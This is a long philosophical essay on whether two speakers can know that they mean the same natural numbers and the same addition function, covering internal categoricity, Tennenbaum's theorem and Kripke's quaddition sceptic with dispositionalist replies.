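5. By induction on Omar-numbers, they prove that every Omar-number is the translation of some Ruth-number. His 0 is the translation of hers. And if y is the translation of x, Omar's successor of y is the translation of her successor of x.

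So t matches the two sequences exactly. The fifth step excludes nonstandard numbers. If Omar's numbers included an extra element c outside the range of t, then "is the translation of a Ruth-number" would be true of his 0, and true of the next number whenever it was true of one, but false of c. By accepting induction for this predicate, Omar rules out any such element.

Several critics think that open-ended induction is second-order logic under another name. Maddy and Väänänen list the American philosopher Hartry Field, Shapiro, and Button and Walsh among them. On this view, accepting induction for every predicate amounts to asserting a sentence that begins "for every property X", and it is just as unclear what "every" covers. Parsons insisted that his rule does not generalise over any range of things. The dispute may not need settling, because the argument uses induction only for a handful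 of predicates built from Ruth's words, Omar's words and t, and two people could agree to those one at a time.

### The missing link

But agreeing to use each other's words in induction isn't enough to make Ruth's and Omar's numbers match, as Maddy and Väänänen show with a simple construction. It starts with two separate copies of the ordinary numbers, one for Ruth and one for Omar, and nothing in the language relates members of one to members of the other. Both copies satisfy induction for every formula in the combined vocabulary, because the ordinary numbers satisfy induction for any property. Omar's copy is then replaced with a nonstandard model in which the same first-order sentences are true. No first-order sentence of the combined vocabulary changes its truth value, so all the induction axioms still hold, but Omar's numbers no longer match Ruth's.

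The translation t, which connects the two number systems, excludes this case. Parsons introduced t by recursion, treating this as part of ordinary arithmetic. Recursion is part of ordinary arithmetic within a single number system, because one number can code a whole finite list of steps. But t runs from one system to the other, and neither Ruth's axioms nor Omar's provide for recursion between systems.

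Väänänen has proved two first-order theorems that link the two number systems. One adds a third system that contains both, obeys the Peano axioms, and has members that code the finite stages of the matching. We can then define a translation between the original two and prove that it is an isomorphism. The other theorem uses only the two systems but assumes that they consist of the same objects.

Maddy and Väänänen judge that neither is quite what Parsons wanted. The first requires Kurt to look at both number systems from a wider standpoint than his own, and the second requires him to know beforehand that he and Michael are talking about the same things. Ruth could also add t to the language, with its two defining equations, and ask Omar to accept induction for it. The five steps then work, but Ruth is now assuming that t exists and that Omar is willing to use it.

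### Internal categoricity

Second-order logic supplies the link without a further assumption, because comprehension provides a property or relation for every formula in the combined vocabulary. In this setting one can prove the following.

For any N, 0 and S and any N′, 0′ and S′, if both triples satisfy the second-order Peano axioms, there is a relation that is an isomorphism between them.

This is the internal categoricity theorem for arithmetic. It resembles Dedekind's theorem, which, as logicians now usually state it, is about sentences and the full interpretations that make them true. The internal theorem is instead a sentence of second-order logic, and it contains no terms for truth, sentence or interpretation. It can be proved by the ordinary rules without claiming that "every property" has its full reading.

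McGee proved a similar theorem for set theory. If the quantifiers of two set theories range over absolutely everything, and in each theory the things that aren't sets form a set, then the pure sets of the two theories, those built up from nothing but sets, are isomorphic.

Button and Walsh say that such theorems can't explain how mathematical words get their meaning or refute Putnam's sceptic, because the theorems aren't about the relation between words and things. Someone could give the internal theorem itself a Henkin interpretation. It would still be true under that interpretation, but the two number systems it matches could both be nonstandard.

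They suggest that Parsons used the theorem for a different purpose. A person answers scepticism about her own words by using them, as when she says that "27" refers to 27. She is still left with the worry that nobody else shares her arithmetic. The theorem addresses this worry by allowing two people who accept each other's axioms to prove that their number systems match, which is what Ruth wants to know. Ernie and Johnny could also use the theorem to match their numbers, but it wouldn't settle whether 3 is a member of 17, just as it wouldn't settle whether Ruth's 0 and Omar's are the same object.

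In *Philosophy and Model Theory* (2018), Button and Walsh explore, but don't endorse, a view they call internalism, on which one does the philosophy of arithmetic entirely by proving things within second-order logic. They derive a further result they call intolerance. For each sentence of arithmetic, one can prove that either it holds in every system that satisfies the axioms, or its negation does. Otherwise the sentence would be true in one system and false in another that is isomorphic to it, which is impossible. So if Ruth and Omar accept the same axioms and she asserts a sentence that he denies, they can't both be right.

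### One structure, undecided truths

Picollo and Waxman think that internalists aren't entitled to conclude that every sentence of arithmetic is determinately true or determinately false, even if internalists are right that the structure is unique.

One of their objections is that internalists can prove intolerance for each sentence separately, but want to assert it of all sentences at once. Similarly, first-order Peano arithmetic proves each instance of the consistency statement but not the general statement. Button and Walsh suggest proving, within second-order arithmetic, that every instance of intolerance has a proof. But by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, second-order arithmetic, if consistent, can't establish in general that whatever it proves is so. One could strengthen the theory with further axioms to that effect, or with a truth predicate. Picollo and Waxman answer that the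 stronger theory would need infinitely many axioms, and the internal categoricity theorem can only be stated for a theory with finitely many.

Their other objection concerns what makes a sentence determinate. The logician J. Barkley Rosser showed how to construct a sentence R that the axioms can neither prove nor refute if they are consistent. By intolerance, either R holds in every system that satisfies the axioms, or its negation does. Internalists take this to mean that R is determinately true or determinately false. But if R is determinately true, say, something about how people use arithmetical words should explain why. The internalist can appeal only to the axioms and the rules of proof, which don't decide R.

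Picollo and Waxman compare this with vagueness. On some theories of vague words, it is determinate that some exact number of hairs marks the point at which a man stops being bald, but no number determinately marks it. Likewise, it may be determinate that either R holds in every number system or its negation does, but not determinate which. This is because, viewed from outside, R is true in some Henkin interpretations and false in others, even though all the number systems within any one interpretation agree about it.

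An obvious reply is that mathematicians often prove that one of two things is true without being able to explain either. Picollo and Waxman accept this for ordinary mathematical facts. But if R is determinate, that is a fact about what words mean, and they think it would be as strange for such a fact to have no explanation as for a word to mean what it does for no reason.

Their argument depends on the premise that only axioms and proofs can explain arithmetical meaning. They attribute this premise to the internalist, and other philosophers reject it. Field, for instance, argues that arithmetical words can have determinate meanings through their connections with physical vocabulary, given certain hypotheses about the cosmos.

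The objection also weakens claims about truth more than it weakens the comparison between Ruth and Omar. Picollo and Waxman grant that, by internalist standards, no sentence can be true in one arithmetical structure and false in another. Ruth and Omar could therefore have matching numbers even if nothing determines whether R is true of them.

### Models, theorems and people's concepts

All these arguments assume that we can learn something about what people have in mind from a mathematical description of structures or proofs. Button and Walsh use "modelism" for the view that the structures mathematicians talk about are best understood as classes of isomorphic models. Maddy and Väänänen compare this with applied mathematics. An engineer may treat water as a continuous fluid without concluding that real water is continuous. Similarly, the existence of nonstandard models doesn't show that anyone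 has nonstandard numbers in mind, or even might have. One has to find out separately which features of the mathematics correspond to features of the people.

That makes Putnam's argument less alarming, but the same point applies to the categoricity theorems on the other side. They assume full induction, so they cannot settle whether people's idea of number includes it.

Maddy and Väänänen think the question is open, and cite experiments by the psychologists Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez. University students saw a picture argument that the first n odd numbers add up to n². It starts with one dot, then three more dots around it make a 2-by-2 square, five more make a 3-by-3 square, and so on. The experimenters concentrated on students who understood the claim and expected it to hold for the next few numbers, and asked them whether it might fail for some large number. Only a third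 of those trained in mathematical proof, and fewer than a tenth of the others, firmly ruled this out. Nearly 40% of the untrained students and 10% of the trained ones thought a large counterexample plausible, and one explanation was that "it's too hard to draw a million dots".

Parsons based the idea of number on an endless series of strings of strokes, |, ||, |||, which anyone can imagine continuing, presumably including these students. Maddy and Väänänen suggest that people may share this picture but understand it differently. Some may assume that a property holds of every number if it holds of the first and always carries over from one number to the next, while others may have no firm view about numbers too large to reach. If so, the everyday concept of number is less definite than Parsons hoped.

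The findings are preliminary, as Maddy and Väänänen say, and can be interpreted another way. A student who has seen five squares may doubt that a picture proves anything about a million dots, yet still accept induction as valid when someone states it. Even so, given these findings, Ruth cannot safely assume that Omar accepts unrestricted induction just because he is an educated adult who is good at sums.

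### What the two must already share

Field asked what entitles one speaker to assume that another's induction extends to predicates the first has introduced. Suppose Omar's numbers include an extra element c, and Ruth asks him whether he accepts induction for "is the translation of a Ruth-number". If he understands this predicate as she does, he should refuse, because it is false of c. But he may think that there are extra Ruth-numbers too, and that c is the translation of one of them. He will then agree, follow every line of the proof and conclude, as she does, that their numbers match, and nothing either of them says will reveal the misunderstanding.

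The argument therefore requires Ruth and Omar to agree on a good deal already. They must understand "not", "if" and "every" alike, and their "every" must range over both people's numbers. Each must understand what the other counts as a number. Both must accept induction for words they have only just learned from each other, and both must accept that the two equations for t define a translation for every Ruth-number, however many steps it is from 0. Button and Walsh discuss a similar requirement in McGee's argument, that one speaker take the other's "everything" to be unrestricted. They reply that a speaker who isn't trying to refute a sceptic may take the other at his word. People do this all the time, usually with good reason, but the conclusion then depends on trust in Omar's words as much as on the proof.

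Even so, the argument makes it harder to suppose that Omar's numbers are different. If they were, and he understood everything else Ruth said, he would see that induction fails for one of her predicates. He would therefore also have to misunderstand her word for number and every explanation she gives of it, so consistently that no conversation ever revealed the mistake. The argument doesn't apply to a speaker who accepts induction only for a fixed set of predicates, or who can't learn to use Ruth's words alongside his own, even if he reliably answers 4 when she asks him for 2+2.

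## Whether being able to calculate singles out the natural numbers

Ruth and Omar can calculate as well as assert axioms. Both learned at school a method of adding that works, given enough paper, even for numbers neither has seen. Some philosophers think that this skill, together with the first-order axioms, already excludes nonstandard numbers. Ruth would then not need to know what Omar means by "every property", or whether he allows her words into induction. They rely on a theorem that the American mathematician Stanley Tennenbaum announced in a one-page abstract in 1959.

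### Tennenbaum's theorem

An algorithm is a step-by-step method that a person or a computer can carry out without judgement. It works on written signs, so we have to label the elements of a nonstandard model before asking whether an algorithm could add them. If the model is countable, we can use the ordinary numerals as labels, in any order, so the label 7 may belong to an extra element. Addition in the model then assigns a label to each pair of labels, and a program might be able to compute it.

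Tennenbaum proved that no program can compute addition or multiplication in a countable nonstandard model of the Peano axioms, however one labels the model's elements. The proof for addition in Smith (2014), *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, goes roughly as follows.

1. Number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let A contain the number of every program that eventually answers 0 when it gets its own number as input. Let B contain the number of every program that answers 1 instead.
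2. No program can separate A from B, that is, always answer, with 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B. Suppose program s did. If it answers 1 to the input s, then s belongs to B, and it should have answered 0. If it answers 0, then s belongs to A, and it should have answered 1.
3. For every ordinary number k, it is true that no number below k turns up in both A and B within k steps. The Peano axioms prove each of these facts, so they hold in the nonstandard model. But no formula is true of the ordinary numbers alone in such a model, because induction would then exclude the extra elements. So the same thing is true of some extra element, e.
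4. Let X contain every ordinary number that, according to the model, turns up in A within e steps. All of A is in X, because a real computation takes an ordinary number of steps, which is fewer than e. Nothing in B is in X, because by line 3 no number turns up in both within e steps. So X separates A from B, and no program can decide what belongs to X.
5. A single element of the model, c, stores the whole of X. Pair 0 with the prime 2, 1 with 3, 2 with 5, 3 with 7 and so on. For any finite part of X, the product of the paired primes is a number that those primes divide and no others do. By reasoning like that in line 3, some element c is divisible by the prime for every member of X and by the prime for no other ordinary number. An extra element can have infinitely many prime divisors.
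6. Suppose a program could add. To find out whether 3 belongs to X, it could search for an element d such that seven d's, plus a remainder between 0 and 6, add up to c. Division with remainder works in every model of the Peano axioms, so the search would end, and 3 belongs to X only if the remainder is 0. The program could do the same for every other number and so decide X, which is impossible.

The theorem doesn't cover everything we do with numbers. Smith mentions that a program can compute the order of some nonstandard models, and the same is true of the successor function. So Omar's ability to name the next number, or to tell which of two numbers is greater, as Benacerraf once required, would not be enough to single out the natural numbers.

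### From adding to the numbers

In *Computational Structuralism*, Halbach and Horsten (2005) argue that numbers are things we calculate with. If nobody could work out the sum of two objects even in principle, they would not be numbers. So there is an algorithm for adding whatever Omar's numerals stand for. If his numbers also satisfy the Peano axioms, by Tennenbaum's theorem they have the standard structure.

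The argument assumes Church's thesis, which is hard to dispute and says that a computer program can compute whatever a person can compute by following a fixed method. It also assumes that Omar accepts some induction. The other axioms hold in Boucher's example, which has one extra point that absorbs everything added to it, and a child could learn to add in it. But Halbach and Horsten need only part of first-order induction. The observer who applies their theorem to Omar needs the concepts of an algorithm and of finiteness, but Omar doesn't.

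Column addition works because "5" and "6" look different, but for a structuralist, a number has no features apart from its place among the others, so a method of calculation has nothing to work on. One could give every number a written name and require an algorithm for the names, but checking that every number had a name would already require being able to exclude the extra elements. Halbach and Horsten therefore take the numbers to be the written signs themselves. Any system of signs, such as Roman or Arabic numerals, will do if it satisfies the Peano axioms and one can calculate in it.

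Requiring that we be able to calculate with the numbers excludes some systems with the right structure. In *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, Horsten imagines an endless, arbitrary sequence of physical objects, with a star as 0, some mud as 1, and a shoe and a cat's hair later on. Addition can be defined on it in the usual way, but nobody could carry it out. The same goes for the Arabic numerals in a scrambled order, with "12" straight after "231".

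### Counting backwards

In *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, Button and Smith deny that the argument would help a sceptic who has learned about nonstandard models and doubts that anything singles out the ordinary ones. They do not think the argument is unsound.

An algorithm for addition has to finish after a finite number of steps. If Omar's numbers include extra elements, he may count those as finite too. He can then say, and even prove, that his school method adds any two of his numbers, though for some pairs the number of steps is one of the extra elements. Maia reports the philosopher Walter Dean's observation that the formal statement "addition is computable" follows from the Peano axioms, so it is true in every nonstandard model. By Ruth's standards no algorithm adds Omar's numbers, but if she tells him so, he will understand "algorithm" in his own way and disagree.

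Button and Smith compare this with a much easier theorem, that a model of the Peano axioms is standard if every element has only finitely many elements below it. One could then argue that because children learn to count backwards, and counting backwards from any number reaches 0 after finitely many steps, the numbers we speak of must be the standard ones. This would not persuade Thoralf, because he doubts that "finitely many" has a definite meaning. Button and Smith think that the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem fails for the same reason, although its longer proof makes the circularity harder to notice.

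They also distinguish Thoralf's worry from Kripke's, because quaddition would eventually lead to disagreement about a particular sum, and nonstandard numbers would not.

### Using a method without a theory of it

Halbach and Horsten anticipate the charge of circularity and reply that they mean computing in the practical sense, not as mathematicians define it. People follow procedures for identifying mushrooms or testing ball bearings without any theory of numbers, and adding numerals on paper is a skill of the same kind. Such a skill can't be reinterpreted the way a theory can, because it doesn't consist of words.

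People's actual skill covers only sums short enough to finish. Going beyond these requires appealing to what people could do in principle, and Button and Smith point out that "in principle" means given any finite number of steps. Imagining a tireless machine doesn't help either. Maia quotes Putnam's remark that "talk of what an ideal machine could do is talk within mathematics".

Horsten later took for granted that people refer to the ordinary numbers, and asked instead what in their practice brings this about. Similarly, philosophers of science need not refute someone who doubts that molecules exist before asking how people came to refer to water molecules.

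He answers that learning to count is not enough to teach a child at school what the natural numbers are. The teacher might add, "and that is all the natural numbers there are", but the child can fully understand this only if she already has the concept she is supposed to be learning. With addition, she only has to follow instructions, such as "28, 23: add!" The method finishes after finitely many steps because of how the world is, and the child needn't know that it does, or even that she is using a method.

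Carrara, Martino and Plebani (2016) object that nobody can understand an algorithm without understanding that it takes finitely many steps. They propose that people have a basic intuition of finiteness, which no axioms capture. Maia defends Horsten by replying that the child has to follow the algorithm, not understand it. That seems right, but Horsten also needs the child's method to cover every number, and for this he relies on the teacher's words, "to find the sum of any two natural numbers, this is what you do". "Any two natural numbers" is no easier to understand than "all the natural numbers there are". If the child only applies the instructions to the numerals in front of her, her skill doesn't settle whether there are numbers that no numeral names.

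Ruth is better placed than Thoralf, because she is asking about Omar and doesn't doubt what she means by "finite". Tennenbaum's theorem leaves her with two possibilities. Either Omar's method covers everything he calls a number, and his numbers are standard, or he calls some things numbers that no method could add. She can't tell which from his answers, because she can only give him sums with ordinary numerals. But the second possibility is strange, because the extra numbers would never be used in his calculations and would matter only to some of his general claims.

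Maia has a further objection, based on the logician Graham Priest's logic, in which a statement can be both true and false. One can then treat all the numbers from 10 upwards as a single object that both is and is not identical to itself. The Peano axioms all remain true, although some are also false, and the addition table is short enough to learn by heart. So Omar's ability to add doesn't rule out this system either, unless we assume that his logic is classical. Few people will think he has such numbers in mind, but that is surely because he denies that 10=11 is true, not because he can add.

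### Time and the meaning of "finite"

The difficulty keeps returning to the word "finite", so one could look outside mathematics for something that gives it a definite meaning. Field proposes that the order of events in time does this. In outline, the argument assumes that events go on happening forever and that no two moments are infinitely far apart. It then considers series of events that have a first and a last member, with each event at least a second after the one before. Given the assumptions, every such series is finite, and there are series of every finite length. So there are finitely many things of some kind exactly when one can pair them off with the events in such a series.

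If Omar's use of "finite" is tied to events in this way, he can't regard an extra element c as having only finitely many numbers below it. A series with one event for each of those numbers would take infinitely many seconds from first to last. He may still believe there is such a series, but then he is wrong about time, in which he and Ruth both live. Clocks and heartbeats cause people to use words like "earlier" and "second", so the reply about cats and cherries, which didn't work for number words, can be used here.

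Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, concedes that this wouldn't persuade anyone already convinced that "finite" is indeterminate. He was writing for people who are strongly inclined to think it determinate but can't see how it could be. On his account, the assumptions about time only have to be true, so these readers don't have to prove them without using the word "finite".

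An obvious objection is that this makes arithmetic depend on physics. If time ends, the series of events stop at some length, and they don't settle what "finite" means beyond it. Field accepts that, on his view, whether "finite" and "natural number" have determinate meanings depends on empirical assumptions. If these are false, a claim about all numbers might not be determinately true even if it holds for every genuine natural number. It would also be indeterminate which sentences are undecidable, since a proof is a finite series of lines. 2+2=4 would not be affected, because its proof is only three lines long.

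But mathematicians are far more confident that "finite" has a definite meaning than anyone is about the distant future of the universe. If astronomers discovered that time will end, hardly anyone would conclude that the word had always been vague. This is good evidence that people don't take its meaning to depend on time, though they could be mistaken about what it depends on. Many people have also never connected numbers with seconds, and Ruth would have to find that connection in Omar's use of his words before she could learn anything about him from the proposal.

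Berry's argument in *Physical Possibility and Determinate Number Theory* assumes less about the actual universe. She argues that, under mild assumptions, people can single out the natural numbers if they can refer determinately to what is physically possible. A universe that ends might have lasted longer, so an end to time would not by itself defeat her argument. But clocks cause people to talk about seconds, and it is less clear that unrealised possibilities cause anyone to say anything. Someone who relies on causes to fix the meaning of "second" would therefore need another way to explain how "physically possible" gets its meaning.

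## Whether past use makes plus mean addition

Suppose Ruth takes Omar at his word that he is talking about the ordinary numbers, with nothing after them. She still doesn't know which function he means by "+". In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke set out an argument that no fact about Omar makes it true that he means addition, not even his past use of the sign, which most people would point to. Kripke found the argument in the later work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and presented it as it had struck him, without endorsing it.

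### 68 and 57

Suppose Omar has never added a number as large as 57. That limit is unrealistically low, but everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so a high enough limit would be true of anyone. When asked for 68+57, Omar works it out, answers 125 and is sure that he is right. A sceptic tells him that until now he has meant quaddition by "+", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The sceptic concludes that if Omar wants to use "+" as he always has, he should answer 5.

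All Omar's past answers, including 55+55=110 and 2+2=4, fit both functions. Even if he and Ruth asserted 2+2=4 together every day of their lives, that would give her no reason to think he means addition rather than quaddition.

Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild". But it isn't contradictory, so if it is false, some fact must make it false. If Omar can't find such a fact, he can't blame ignorance, since the sceptic grants him full knowledge of himself. She asks about his past use because he can't coherently doubt, while using the word "plus", that he means plus by it. But if nothing made him mean addition last year, nothing makes him mean it now, since in a year she could ask the same question about today.

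Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that no facts about Omar determine that his "+" means addition rather than quaddition. The second is that if no facts determine this, it isn't true that he means addition. Most replies try to refute the first premise by naming a fact that does determine it. Kripke required any such fact to settle the right answer to every sum, which is the extensionality condition, and to show why Omar is justified in answering 125. Philosophers agree much less about the second condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some take it to mean that the fact must imply what Omar ought to say, and others that it must guide him as he answers or be something he can consult.

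### A doubt about ordinary numbers

Kripke's doubt arises even if Omar's numbers include no extra elements, because quaddition is a function on the ordinary numbers. Dedekind's theorem shows that Omar's numbers match Ruth's, but addition and quaddition both exist on those numbers. The theorem guarantees that their sums match too only if Omar's "+" obeys the two addition equations, which is what the sceptic disputes. Tennenbaum's theorem doesn't help either, because quaddition is also computable. A program for it needs only one more line than a program for addition, to check whether either number is 57 or more.

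Ruth could detect quaddition, unlike nonstandard numbers, by asking Omar for a sum such as 68+57. If he answers 125, the sceptic can raise the threshold in quaddition's definition from 57 to a number Omar hasn't yet reached. Ruth can rule out any one rival function this way, but infinitely many others remain however many questions she asks.

### A rule he learned at school

Omar may object that he didn't learn addition from examples alone. His teacher taught him to write one number under the other, add the columns from right to left and carry a 1 whenever a column comes to 10 or more. He applied this method to 68 and 57 and got 125. Kripke considers the objection that the sceptic ignores such instruction, and that a competent adder has a general rule engraved on his mind "as on a slate".

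The sceptic answers that a rule consists of signs, and that Omar's past use of these signs is as limited as his past use of "+". Perhaps by "add the columns" he meant adding them if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise writing 5. Everything he has done so far fits that meaning too. The same doubt applies to the two addition equations, since Omar may not mean "all numbers" as Ruth does. Omar could state a second rule for interpreting the first, but he would then need a third for interpreting the second.

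Other things Omar might find in his mind raise the same difficulty. A picture of two heaps pushed together, or a special feeling that accompanies the word "plus", doesn't determine what to do with 68 and 57 until someone decides how to apply it. The sceptic's question covers thoughts as well as words, so if someone says that Omar intended to add, she will ask what made it an intention to add. Even if the sense of "+", as Frege understood senses, fixes every sum, something about Omar must make that sense the one he grasps, rather than the sense of a sign for quaddition.

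The best reply is that the regress never starts, because understanding a sign doesn't always involve interpreting it, as the philosophers John McDowell and Barry Stroud argue. Omar has learned to add, so when he sees "68+57" he adds, without first choosing a reading. This seems true to experience, and it explains why a longer list of rules would never have satisfied the sceptic. But she can ask her question without mentioning rules or interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Stroud that one can still ask what makes some uses of a sign correct and others incorrect.

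### Simplicity and natural functions

Quaddition looks contrived, and a scientist choosing between two hypotheses that fit the data equally well would choose the simpler one. Ruth can reasonably do the same. If Omar means one function or the other, addition is by far the better guess.

But this assumes that there is a fact for her to guess at, which the sceptic denies. Simplicity also poorly explains how Omar knows what he means. Kripke and the British philosopher Crispin Wright point out that he doesn't infer it from his past answers, as he would have to if he were choosing the best explanation of them.

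The American philosopher David Lewis used simplicity to explain what makes it true that Omar means addition. In his view some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. Being green is more natural than being green before some date and blue afterwards, because all green things resemble one another, while a green thing from before the date needn't resemble a blue one from after it. When a speaker's use of a word fits several candidates, he thought, the word stands for the most natural of them. Adding is doing the same thing throughout, but "quadding is worse by a disjunction", as Lewis put it, because its definition needs an "or". People can still mean quaddition, as readers of Kripke do when they use his word for it, because they have learned a definition that addition doesn't fit. Naturalness matters only when use leaves more than one candidate open, and nothing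 in Omar's use suggests that he intends to do something different from 57 onwards.

Lewis also needed natural properties for his theory of the laws of nature, so the proposal isn't an ad hoc answer to Kripke. But Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that covers both the properties in physical laws and mathematical functions. One could measure a function's naturalness by the length of its definition, though length depends on the language. In a language with a short sign for quaddition, addition would have the longer definition. Lewis has to say that such a language has the wrong basic vocabulary.

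The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two more objections. First, people usually have authority about what they mean, which is hard to explain if meaning depends partly on naturalness, about which they have no special authority. Second, the account seems to give the speaker no role in singling out a function. The first objection is not decisive, because what makes a belief true need not be what the believer consults, but Lewis would still have to explain why people are so rarely wrong about what they mean.

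James Shaw has tried to keep Lewis's insight without his theory of properties. On his account, developed in 2023 and 2024, "+" means addition because addition is the most regular and uniform way to continue from the clearly good past uses of the sign. He takes "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday sense. This makes it less mysterious that speakers know what they mean, because they can recognise a regular continuation. It also makes meaning depend on what strikes people as regular, so a creature with very different ideas of regularity could mean something else by "+" after the same training.

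### What Omar would have said

Before anyone asked Omar for 68+57, it was true that he would answer 125 if asked. Perhaps to mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum in reply to any question of the form "x+y". This view, called dispositionalism, doesn't rely on rules that Omar has to interpret, and it covers questions he has never been asked. It is the most widely discussed reply to Kripke, who raised three objections to it, based on finitude, error and normativity.

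The objection from finitude is that Omar's dispositions don't cover every sum. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition wherever Omar has any disposition to answer, and equals 5 everywhere else. His dispositions fit this new function just as well as they fit addition.

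The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions extend just as far. A fragile glass would break if struck on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, the answer to an enormous sum is the one Omar would reach by repeating procedures that he is disposed to use. Boghossian thinks the comparison fails. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing it, but Omar might need a brain the size of the universe to handle the largest sums. With such a brain he might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we would not conclude that he has the ability to do so now.

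One could include the larger brain among the ideal conditions, and claim that Omar means addition because he would give the sum if he had unlimited time, memory and attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* objects that such conditions are too remote from reality to support a claim about what he is disposed to do. Kripke objected that the claim is circular, because we expect the improved Omar to give the sum only if we have already assumed that he means addition. If he means quaddition, the extra memory will help him notice that the numbers are large and answer 5.

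The objection from error is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Omar always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19+19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function whose value for 19 and 19 is 28, so his answer is right. To call it a mistake, we have to distinguish what he is trying to do from what he does, or competence from performance, and we can't draw that distinction from his dispositions to answer alone.

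### Building large sums from small steps

Jared Warren published the most detailed recent defence of dispositionalism in 2020. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, explains how it deals with finitude. When asked for 1,091+2,906, Omar is disposed to add 1 and 6, then 9 and 0, then 0 and 9, then 1 and 2, and so to arrive at 3,997, rather than to produce the answer at once. For an enormous sum, he is still disposed to carry out the step each column requires, though not to complete the whole series. Omar has what Warren calls a composite disposition to give an answer if his dispositions for the single steps would produce that answer when linked together.

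Guardo imagines someone who adds so slowly that he would die before reaching the fourteenth column of a fifteen-digit sum. If that column contains a 1 and a 3, he is still disposed to add 1 and 3. Each step involves only two digits and a carried 0 or 1, so there are 200 possible cases, and most schoolchildren can manage all of them. Since no step requires a larger brain than Omar's, the comparison with Magnus Carlsen no longer applies.

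The sceptic can still ask why the steps should be linked in this way. Omar is also disposed to grow old and stop. Alexander Bird and Toby Handfield had already asked dispositionalists why a disposition to answer should count when a disposition to wither and decay would prevent it from ever showing itself. Warren could say that ageing interferes with adding and is not part of it. That is plausible, but it makes his answer to finitude depend on his answer to error, as he accepts.

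His answer to error places three conditions on the dispositions that count.

1. Conditions are normal. Nothing inside or outside Omar, such as drink, exhaustion or a drug in the air, interferes with his general mental functioning.
2. The disposition is general. In the overwhelming majority of normal situations, he gives the answer in question.
3. The answer is stable. As he checks it again and again, the proportion of different answers tends towards zero.

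Warren holds that "+" means addition for Omar if his dispositions of this kind yield the sum. If Omar answers 5 to 2+2 after a sleepless night, that counts as a mistake on this view, because he would answer differently when rested. Forgetting to carry in the seventeenth column of a long sum is also a mistake, because he nearly always carries there when nothing is wrong with him.

### Replies to Warren

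The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Omar could meet all three conditions and still mean some function other than addition, in which case his clear-headed, stable answers would regularly be wrong. There are infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to see how a description of normal situations could exclude them all without stipulating that he means addition. A defender can answer that Warren is saying what meaning addition consists in. If Warren is right, nobody could have these dispositions and mean something else, even though supposing so involves no logical contradiction. The encyclopedia's notes discuss this defence and reply that Warren must still say why we should expect conditions described without reference to meaning to pick out addition. But Omar's answers under the three conditions are plausibly sums, although the conditions don't mention addition. It is harder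 to explain why those answers should settle what he means.

Guardo develops that question into what he calls the Privilege Argument. Omar is disposed to answer one way when sober and perhaps another when drunk, and he has both dispositions all the time. Warren chooses the sober ones. If he chose the others, "+" would mean something strange, and we would reject the theory. Guardo thinks this shows that Warren's theory, unlike some others, isn't obviously absurd, but doesn't explain why being sober makes an answer right. He asks no more of Warren's theory than of other scientific reductions. For example, neuroscientists who claim that general knowledge is stored in the neocortex offer some account of what is special about it, based on brain injuries and scans.

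Guardo's question also applies to small, familiar sums. Omar has worked out 2+2 many times, and if he has usually answered 4 but once, when drunk, answered 5, both answers are part of his past use. Nothing in the record of his answers marks one as correct and the other as a slip. The usual account, in which past use settles the old sums and the sceptic can question only new ones, therefore overstates what past use settles. To count a past answer as evidence that Omar meant addition, Ruth has to assume that the answer was correct by his own standard.

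Warren can't reply that the sober dispositions count because they produce correct answers, since they are supposed to determine which answers are correct. He argues instead from history that human mental faculties developed in certain surroundings, and that whatever belonged to those surroundings, such as oxygen, isn't an interference. This may well distinguish a working brain from a malfunctioning one without mentioning meaning, but it doesn't explain why the working brain's answers should be the standard for other answers. Similarly, we call a glass packed in foam fragile because of what it would do unpacked, but this only describes the glass, which doesn't make a mistake when it fails to break.

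In any case, Berg (2025) argues in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* that the conditions don't exclude every rival function. Suppose Omar works out 68+57 over and over, and answers 125 every time. The sceptic suggests that he means temporal quaddition, on which the right answer is 5 at every prime-numbered attempt (the second, third, fifth and so on) and 125 at the rest. By that standard he is wrong at 25 of the first 100 attempts, 168 of the first 1,000 and 78,498 of the first million. Since the proportion of errors tends towards zero, his answers are as stable for temporal quaddition as Warren requires them to be for addition.

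Temporal quaddition isn't a function of two numbers, because its value also depends on the number of attempts. But dispositionalists can't rule it out for that reason until they explain what makes Omar's "+" stand for a function of two numbers, since that is part of what he means by it. Warren also doesn't require that errors never occur in normal situations, because he admits that some causes of error may escape any description of normality. Berg considers this the central weakness. If Omar makes a mistake when all the conditions hold, his answer must be wrong by some standard, but the dispositions that were supposed to provide the standard include the disposition to give that answer.

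Berg's clearest cases are about trees and animals. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches may call both "elms", calmly and consistently, in good light. On Warren's account, he means "elm or beech" by "elm". But he knows that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them, so it is more natural to say that he means elm and often gets it wrong. Omar's failure to carry is similar if it comes from settled habit rather than tiredness.

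The best reply considers more of what the person would do. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie a word's meaning to one isolated disposition to use it, and that all of a speaker's dispositions together may determine what he means. Omar answers 28 to 19+19, but he may also be disposed to count 38 marbles when he puts two groups of 19 together, to notice the conflict and to withdraw the 28. These other dispositions surely bear on what he means. But the reply also needs a way to decide which dispositions determine the meaning when they conflict, and Guardo could ask his question about that decision too. Berg adds that accepting a correction makes sense only if it fits what the speaker meant all along, so his willingness to accept it can't be what gives his word that meaning.

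### Would and should

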